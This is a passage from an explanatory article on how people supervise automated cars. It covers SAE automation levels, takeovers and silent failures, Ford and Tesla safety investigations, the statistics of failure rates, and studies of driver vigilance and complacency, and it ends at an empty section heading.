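# Human Supervision of Automated Driving: System Reliability, Driver Attention, Understanding of Risk and Recorded Data

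## What the human supervisor of an automated car is asked to do

In human-supervised automated driving, a vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a person remains responsible for correcting it. That person may be the car's owner, an employee in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, or someone working remotely. Carmakers have sold such vehicles since the mid-2010s, and companies that run driverless taxis also employ people to help vehicles that run into problems.

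Supervising an automated car is a different job from driving one. Someone who steers by hand has to watch the road and gets constant feedback, because every small movement of the wheel shows how the car responds. With the automation on, the supervisor has little or nothing to do by hand and must watch for a mistake that may not happen for hours. When it does happen, the supervisor has no more time to act than a driver would. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 meters per second, so a person who needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake will have traveled about 125 meters.

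### The levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users. The task does not include deciding where to go. The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in fair weather or one district of a city. Either a person resumes driving, or the vehicle comes to a stable stop, which the standard calls a "minimal risk condition."

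The six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a person could drive). Three of them matter most for supervision.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after a request or an evident fault in the vehicle |
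| 4, high automation | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | The system | The system, by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop |

A Level 4 robotaxi carrying only passengers is in "driverless operation", the standard's term for a vehicle on the road with nobody aboard who is driving or must be ready to take over.

A level applies to the feature running at a given moment, not to the car, so the same person can go from driver to passenger and back during one journey. The level also describes a person's role rather than their behavior. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front) still has the driver's role. An investigator who knows only that a car was at Level 2 can therefore tell who should have been watching the road, but not whether that person was watching.

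A Level 2 driver must continuously monitor the road and the system, without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. She may look away from the road, but must respond to the system's request to intervene and to a burst tire that she can feel through the seat. She does not have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

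These distinctions are not well understood outside engineering. Kim (2026) observes that J3016 is written in language for experts, although the media and the public also use its levels. The September 2026 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has plainer labels. Level 2 is now driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary", and at Level 3 a person must drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". Informal labels still appear, such as the "Level 2++" system that King (2026) reviews in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. J3016 has no such level, and the driver must still supervise the system as at Level 2. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

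### Takeovers and silent failures

A takeover is the moment when a person resumes control of the car. The system may request it, or the person may notice a problem and take the wheel without a request.

SAE International's standard, J3016, defines a Level 3 system as able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests that the human take over, but gives no more exact figure. At Level 2, the driver must take on the entire driving task "immediately" whenever necessary, according to the standard's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Even when a system reports a failure, the driver may get no advance warning. In one of J3016's examples, a camera fault stops a steering feature from reading the lane markings, and the feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off at the same moment. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness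 and intervention management* (2025), a Level 2 specification that compiles requirements from regulators and standards bodies, sets no technical thresholds and so gives no figure in seconds either. The time a person needs will vary anyway, and an earlier ISO report (2020) on returning from automated to manual driving includes driving position and posture among the human states to consider.

A silent failure is one that the system neither detects nor announces, so only the supervisor can catch it. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, can put the driver in the same position even when nothing has broken. Its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford chose this limit because sensors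 at long range may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. Separate collision-warning and emergency-braking systems remain, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to react to a stationary target at high speed in the dark.

If a Level 1 or 2 feature does not slow for a stopped car, J3016 would not class this as a system failure, because the term excludes temporary lapses caused by the feature's design limits. The distinction makes no practical difference to the supervisor, who faces the same danger and may get no alert, as in two crashes in 2024 that killed three people.

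A silent failure is in one respect worse at Level 3, because nobody has the job of catching it. The system monitors its own performance while the user may be reading, and it issues no takeover request for a hazard that its sensors miss. Level 3 therefore depends on the system's ability to recognize its own limits.

### Four kinds of supervisor

J3016 uses the verb "supervise" only for drivers at Levels 1 and 2. The broader everyday sense is more useful for comparing the people who back up automated vehicles, because their jobs share a purpose but differ in almost every other way.

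The driver of a Level 2 car, who needs only an ordinary driving license, watches the road through the windshield and checks the system's state on the instrument panel. If a hazard appears, she must respond with the wheel and pedals in the time available. She also has to keep track of which mode the system is in. BlueCruise, as NTSB investigators describe it, has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode with different icons. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways and up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past that speed, the system switches to the hands-required mode. The driver must watch the road in both modes.

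A Level 3 user has the same controls but may be looking at something else. When the system asks her to take over, she must work out what is going on and then choose between driving on and stopping. In an example from SAE International, a car using a traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene, and the user takes over and steers around it. If she does not respond, the vehicle may be able, as a last resort, to make a controlled stop along its current path, possibly in a live lane.

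Safety operators are paid to sit in a test vehicle or robotaxi and intervene when necessary. They have a driver's view and controls. The software under test may be meant for Level 4, but until it has been shown to be reliable, the operator cannot count on a warning or an automatic safe stop and must be ready to intervene immediately, as at Level 2. Unlike private drivers using Level 2 systems, safety operators have an employer who can select them, train them and limit their shifts. Employment alone does not ensure that they watch the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking away from the road.

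The remote assistant's role differs from the other roles. SAE International defines remote assistance as event-driven information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. In one example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The vehicle does all the driving throughout. A person who steers and brakes from a distance is a remote driver, which is a separate role. Because the car is standing still, the assistant has more time than anyone behind a wheel, though that time is limited if the car is blocking a lane. The assistant joins only when the vehicle calls, so this kind of remote assistance offers no protection against a silent failure, which generates no call.

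### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this predicament decades before these cars existed. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and nobody may have thought about how to support a person in doing them. These tasks are essentially monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

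Taking over requires skill, and physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may no longer be proficient. Operators must take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, and that takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act quickly without that preparation has minimal information to work with.

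Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An automatic alarm would still require someone to notice when it fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic difficulty is that a company installs the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" where the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information than a person can handle.

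Not all of this applies to cars. Most drivers still drive by hand for part of the week, so their skills should fade more slowly, although Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. A road also changes more than a dial does, so the half-hour figure may not hold for driving. Stopping a car is less disruptive than shutting down a chemical works, at least where there is somewhere safe to stop.

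Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable where a process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without prior warning, she held that a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Failures in highway driving develop within seconds, and a driver can get prior warning from brake lights and swerving cars ahead only by watching the road. Applied to Level 2 designs, her argument seems to explain the consequences of lapses in attention more than it proves that supervision must fail.

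### From Williston to the robotaxis of 2026

The problem she described became serious on public roads in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the system nor the driver braked, and the driver died.

Level 2 systems do far more of the driving than they did ten years ago, but they still need the driver. Mercedes-Benz is offering MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from starting point to destination on city streets, through an early-access program in selected California cities from December 2026, as Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in November. The driver must keep hands on the wheel. A separate hands-free system, which works at up to 85 mph on approved highways, is due in the United States in spring 2027, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing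 Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Drivers already use Ford's BlueCruise by subscription, and Ford plans a hands-free system for an electric pickup priced at $28,350, so this kind of supervision is moving beyond expensive cars.

Several carmakers are still planning systems that let the driver look away from the road. General Motors will introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and is targeting deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

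Level 4, by contrast, is in daily service. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses Waymo's cars to explain the level. Walford (2026) reported in the December *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a fully driverless service had opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June, and its *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China released its own mandatory national safety standard in August.

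### Four questions for safe supervision

The safety of each of these arrangements depends on how often the system fails, whether the person is watching when it does, whether they know what to watch for, and whether the records show what happened.

Reliability and attention have to be judged together, because the rate of uncaught failures equals the rate of failures multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. To use invented figures, if a system needs rescuing once every 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses one case in a hundred, one failure goes uncaught every million miles. If engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, but the supervisor, who has seen it work for months, now misses one case in ten, there is still one uncaught failure every million miles. Automation complacency is psychologists' term for this reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. Bainbridge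 expected that operators would not monitor equipment effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time. The strength of this effect in cars needs to be measured.

An attentive driver also needs to understand the system. She can look straight at a stopped car and still wait too long to brake because she wrongly believes that her own car is about to do so. Investigators need records of what the system did, what it displayed and what the driver did to distinguish that mistake from a lapse of attention. The same records are needed to replace the invented figures with real ones.

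## Estimating how often the system will need its supervisor

The failure rate that matters to a supervisor is how many times per mile the car would crash if nobody intervened. A single figure can mislead, because some failures are much easier to catch than others. The system may warn of a fault, or it may fail without warning. It may also hit something while working exactly as designed, because its engineers decided that it should not respond in that situation.

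A failure is easiest to catch when the system announces it in time. When a car drives into fog, the system must recognize that its cameras can no longer see properly, decide whether to continue, alert the driver and hand over control. Each stage uses up time that the driver needs. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asks Tesla how long each stage takes. An alert can come too late to help. In Philadelphia in March 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped car at about 72 mph. NTSB investigators found that the Ford's collision-warning system had requested an alert at most 0.2 seconds before impact, when the two cars were about 6 meters apart.

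### Why Ford's cruise control does not slow for stopped cars above 65 mph

The Philadelphia crash, and a similar one in San Antonio a week earlier, exposed the 65 mph limit that Ford had built into BlueCruise's cruise control. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never classified it as moving. A car that broke down before the sensors detected it therefore counts as stationary, but one that brakes to a halt while they are tracking it does not.

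Ford set the limit to avoid false braking, which radar is prone to cause. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but bridge abutments and overpasses also reflect its signal. The NTSB explains that the risk of selecting the wrong target grows with distance, and a fast car has to start braking far from an obstacle.

Engineers therefore have to choose how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before the system brakes. With a lower threshold, the system brakes for more stopped cars but also brakes suddenly for more bridges. Better sensors can reduce both missed cars and needless braking, but with any given equipment, reducing one increases the other. Ford in effect chose the highest possible threshold for speeds above 65 mph, where the system does not brake for stationary objects. Below that speed, the car slows only if the sensors establish that the object is a hazard.

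Emergency braking involves the same choice, but a false alarm matters more because the car brakes harder. Ford's system braked only if it had high confidence in the combined data from radar and camera. The collision warning, which alerts the driver without braking, could respond to a moving object on radar alone. According to data from the Philadelphia car, the system was tracking a moving car two seconds before impact, probably one that was swerving around the stopped vehicles. It registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 meters away. The camera had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from radar, and the system's confidence was too low for it to request braking. Even full braking at that point would have slowed the car by less than 10 mph.

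A design limit will cause failures, and it doesn't take statistics to know that. The failure rate is how often a car traveling above 65 mph comes up behind a stationary vehicle on the roads where people use the system. A million miles on free-flowing freeways might include hardly any such cases, so a clean record over those miles would be no evidence that the car can handle one. Test ratings can be just as uninformative. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, did well in three rating organizations' collision-avoidance tests, but none of them had tested it against a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph.

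Automatic emergency braking will have a larger role under a US standard that most new light vehicles must meet from September 2029. It will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least engage at speeds up to about 90 mph. The standard does not specify how much the braking must slow the car above 62 mph. The NTSB gave the example of a car travelling at 74 mph that starts to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

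Carmakers could also close the gap by limiting the automation to speeds its sensors can handle. BlueCruise's hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph. The NTSB has recommended federal guidelines that would tie a system's maximum speed to what it can do.

### Tesla's degradation detector

Silent failures are harder to study because the system's own records don't flag them. An open federal investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that Tesla owners can use on city streets as well as highways. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

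NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

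The same glare that hides the car in front from the cameras can therefore also go undetected by the software that should report it. The driver, who may see better than the cameras, then has no particular reason to suspect that the cameras are impaired. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation almost a year later, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated detector or which cars had it.

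The July 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests. One is for material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone. Another concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards, the same trade-off that Ford faced.

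Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. By early December NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars excludes failures that drivers caught and crashes that nobody linked to FSD, so it is not a failure rate. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Six more recent incidents were awaiting analysis when the investigation moved to its present stage.

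### From failures to crashes

Multiplying the failure rate by the share that the supervisor misses gives the rate of uncaught failures. A crash rate needs one more term, for the harm that the system does by acting when it should not:

**crashes per mile = (failures needing rescue per mile × share that the supervisor misses) + crashes per mile caused by needless interventions**

A needless intervention is an action the system should not have taken, such as braking hard for a shadow. Even if needless interventions are ignored, a more reliable system can be less safe, as two hypothetical systems show.

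| | Failures needing rescue | Share missed | Resulting crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| Improved system | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |

The improved system is ten times as reliable but crashes twice as often, because its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures. For it to crash no more often than the original, its supervisor could miss at most one failure in 100. Only experiments can show whether complacency makes real supervisors that much worse at catching failures.

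Failures can become very rare for each driver while remaining common across a fleet. Suppose a system fails and needs its driver to take over once every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the automation always on will go about four years between failures, and may sell the car having seen only one or two. A million such drivers would have about 240,000 failures a year between them, or more than 650 a day.

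The formula is more accurate when it treats announced and silent failures separately. Suppose the earlier system announces 900 of its 1,000 failures per million miles. If the supervisor misses one announced failure in 10,000 and one silent failure in 100, the announced failures cause 0.09 crashes per million miles and the silent ones cause one. Silent failures, though only a tenth of the total, then cause more than nine-tenths of the crashes. An engineering team that halved the number of announced failures would reduce total failures by 45% but crashes by only about 4%.

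Needless interventions by the system can also cause crashes. Suppose that the same system brakes needlessly once every 5,000 miles, and that one such event in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision. That adds 0.2 crashes per million miles to the original one, for a total of 1.2. If the carmaker then sets the system to brake more readily, so that failures needing rescue fall by half but needless braking triples, the total becomes 0.5 plus 0.6, or 1.1. The additional needless braking offsets 0.4 of the 0.5 crashes per million miles that the change prevents.

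In practice, false braking seems to have been less harmful than this. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 incidents. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it stated that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Some of the data were consistent with the timing of Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar may have affected both sides of the trade-off, although neither investigation has established how much it contributed.

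### Counting rescues

The number of driver interventions is the obvious measure of the failure rate, but an unreliable one. Drivers take over for many reasons, such as a missed exit, a slow truck ahead or an uncomfortable lane change. A cautious person may intervene ten times for every time the car would have crashed. The count also leaves out the most important failures, which are those the supervisor missed. It can even fall when the software has not changed, because a driver who has come to trust the system will let it continue in doubtful situations where she used to take over.

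In the mid-2010s, California began requiring companies that test automated vehicles to file annual disengagement reports, which count only the occasions when the technology failed or safety required the operator to take control. The companies themselves judge which takeovers qualify. A company that tests on difficult streets will report more disengagements than one that keeps to wide suburban roads, even if its software is better. The reports cover test vehicles, not the Level 2 cars that people buy.

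Another method is to simulate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Engineers take the recorded scene at the moment of the takeover, let the driving software continue in a simulator, and see whether the car hits anything. Schwall and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety operators and 65,000 driverless miles. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 18 actually happened, and the other 29, which a count of real collisions would have missed, occurred only in simulation.

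The simulated result depends on how the other road users behave once the recording no longer shows what they would have done. A simulated driver behind the car may brake promptly and avoid a collision, but a real driver might have been looking at a phone and braked too late. Simulation can also miss silent failures. If the car's sensors never detected an object, a simulation built from the car's own detections will omit it too, and the software will appear to drive safely. Someone has to find the object in the raw video and add it to the simulation.

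Investigators also have to decide which crashes to attribute to the system, because a driver who grabs the wheel a second before impact has technically switched to manual driving. In the Tesla case, NHTSA therefore includes any crash in poor visibility if FSD was engaged at some point in the preceding 15 seconds.

### How far a clean record goes

Drivers often judge a system by how long it has gone without a problem. If no events occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n* per mile, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

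The rule follows from the probability of seeing no failures. If failures happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, so e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 and *rn* = 2.996, or about 3. A driver who has gone 12,000 miles without needing to rescue the car can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than one failure per 4,000 miles. If the true rate were one per 10,000 miles, about 30% of drivers would still go 12,000 miles without a failure.

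In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths, using a US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than ordinary driving. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on close to 100 deaths.

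For a supervised car, driving these distances tests the car and its supervisor together. A fleet might cover 275 million miles without a death because its software is excellent or because its drivers are alert, and the total doesn't show which. Failures that require the supervisor to intervene are much more frequent than deaths, so they are easier to study. Showing that a system has such a failure less than once every 50,000 miles takes only 150,000 miles without one, which a small test fleet can drive in a few months.

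That figure assumes that the test miles resemble future miles. If 1% of driving takes place in fog or strong glare, 150,000 miles include only 1,500 in those conditions, and driving them without a failure rules out only failure rates above one per 500 miles. Software updates cause a similar problem, because miles driven on an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. A change that fixes one failure may introduce another.

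The rule also applies to counts of incidents, not just miles. With no collisions in about 25,900 phantom-braking incidents, the upper bound on the collision rate is roughly one per 8,600 incidents. This holds only if the reported incidents are typical and any collision would have appeared in the same records.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

The recent federal figures count complaints and crashes, not how often drivers had to intervene. For phantom braking in the 2021 and 2022 Teslas, NHTSA gives 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Software that Tesla released in February and March 2022 to address the problem may partly explain the low numbers. But complaints also tend to rise with publicity. Owners' reports to the agency rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and the agency noted that they coincided with a recall, press coverage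 and the opening of its investigation. Owners who have learned to press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason may also have stopped reporting it.

Investigators lack good mileage data for turning the crash counts into rates. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' mileage in every month since July 2024, broken down by FSD, the older Autopilot modes, cruise control and manual driving. With that data, investigators could calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole. To judge the degradation detector, they would also need the miles driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. Nobody can infer those miles from the total, because some drivers turn the system off in bad conditions and others rely on it more.

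Tesla owners have also set up a public website where they log their drives and interventions. It comes closest to measuring how often a supervisor will have to intervene, but the contributors are volunteers who choose their own routes and decide for themselves which interventions were critical. Enthusiasts may log hundreds of uneventful commutes, while other people sign up only after a bad scare. The first bias makes interventions look rarer than they are and the second makes them look more common, and the logs alone cannot show which is stronger.

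## Testing whether people stay attentive and take over in time

Researchers have to observe drivers to estimate the share of failures that drivers miss. They have mostly measured where drivers look while the automation is on and how long drivers take to resume control.

A driver supervising an automated car can miss a problem for several reasons. Her attention may fade on a long drive, or she may have grown complacent. She may be looking at the road without keeping track of the cars around her. She may be half asleep or using her phone. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. A rest break helps with tiredness, for example, but not with texting.

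### Fading vigilance

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps and had to report occasional double jumps.

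*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes an early experiment in which people's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. People miss more signals when the signals are rare, brief, or unpredictable in time and place, and the failures of a reliable car are often all three. People who train on frequent signals go on detecting more of them after the signals become rare, so someone who learns to supervise on a car that hardly ever fails may miss more of its failures.

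People sometimes miss signals they are able to see. In many of these experiments, people could still tell a signal from the background as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence before responding, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. A driver in that state might see her car drift toward the lane line and wait a moment too long to see whether it corrects itself.

Driving differs from watching a pointer, and some of the differences help people stay attentive. When people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. Performance also held steady on tasks that people had practiced until they became automatic. But during a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, people watching for hazards detected fewer of them as time went on.

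### Complacency

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested automation complacency with a simple flight simulation. Each of 24 adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. The participant had ten seconds to catch any fault the software missed. The test had 12 ten-minute blocks, with 16 faults in each.

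For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The people with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, but detection stayed low among those with constant reliability. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did worse than the changing-reliability group.

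In this experiment, steady performance made people complacent, and the level of reliability made no significant difference. This supports the idea that people stop checking a system that behaves the same way for a long time. It does not show that they check a 99.99% reliable system less than a 99% reliable one, which was the assumption behind the invented figures earlier. The researchers suspected that complacency would limit performance even at reliabilities close to 100%, but the best software they tested missed two faults every ten minutes.

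Complacency also depended on people having other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had several tasks, the constant-reliability group fell behind the variable-reliability group at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that complacency is largely a result of how people divide their attention, because they neglect the task that the automation seems to be handling. A Level 2 driver has only the automated driving to supervise, unless she chooses to do something else at the same time.

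### Lost awareness, drowsiness and deliberate distraction

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. A person driving by hand checks the mirrors before changing lanes and so knows about the truck coming up on the left, but a supervisor can stare straight ahead for ten minutes without learning that it is there. Reviewing earlier work in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) treat it as widely accepted that driving automation lowers situation awareness and makes drivers drowsier. Drowsiness is the hardest of these states for a driver to correct, because willpower does not keep a sleepy person awake for long.

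Vigilance fades over time, but a driver can decide to pick up a phone in the first minute, so timing helps to separate deliberate distraction from a loss of vigilance. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* analyzed video of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to find out whether inattention grew with the time Autopilot had been on. Immediately after the drivers switched it on, glances down and toward the center console rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. This was too soon for fatigue to be the cause, so these owners seem to have treated the automation as an opportunity to do something else.

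### What cameras in cars have recorded

In an early test around 2012, Google lent employees prototype cars that drove themselves on freeways. It required the employees to watch the road and filmed them during the trips. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. The company gave up on designs that relied on a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

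Later studies filmed people driving cars on sale to the public. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, gave ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate and told them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. Both their individual glances and their longest periods of looking away lasted longer with Autopilot on. A driver is most likely to miss a failure during those periods, which an average like 74% can obscure.

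*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary highway conditions. While it was on, drivers made fewer off-road glances related to driving, a likely sign of reduced situation awareness. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were downward or toward the center console and were unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels 63 meters.

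Neither study followed people long enough to see habits form. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial with MIT, later found errors in the coding of the video. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a month drivers were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

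*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024; journal article 2025) extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups, with the earlier volunteers in Group A. Analysts recorded how much of their time on highways drivers spent handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
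|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the two halves of the trial. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. These percentages call for caution because some represent little time, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Some behavior also remained rare despite a large relative increase. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist driving with both hands off the wheel rose about twelvefold, but only from 0.5% to 6.2%.

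Group C might have differed because its members drove twice as much as the others, used software that Volvo had updated twice, and received training that emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasized its limitations. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they saved it for easy stretches of highway, they might have been just as distracted there without it. Still, all three groups spent more time distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the second half of the trial, and the early results for A and B suggest that a one-week study could have missed the change.

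### Recent simulator experiments

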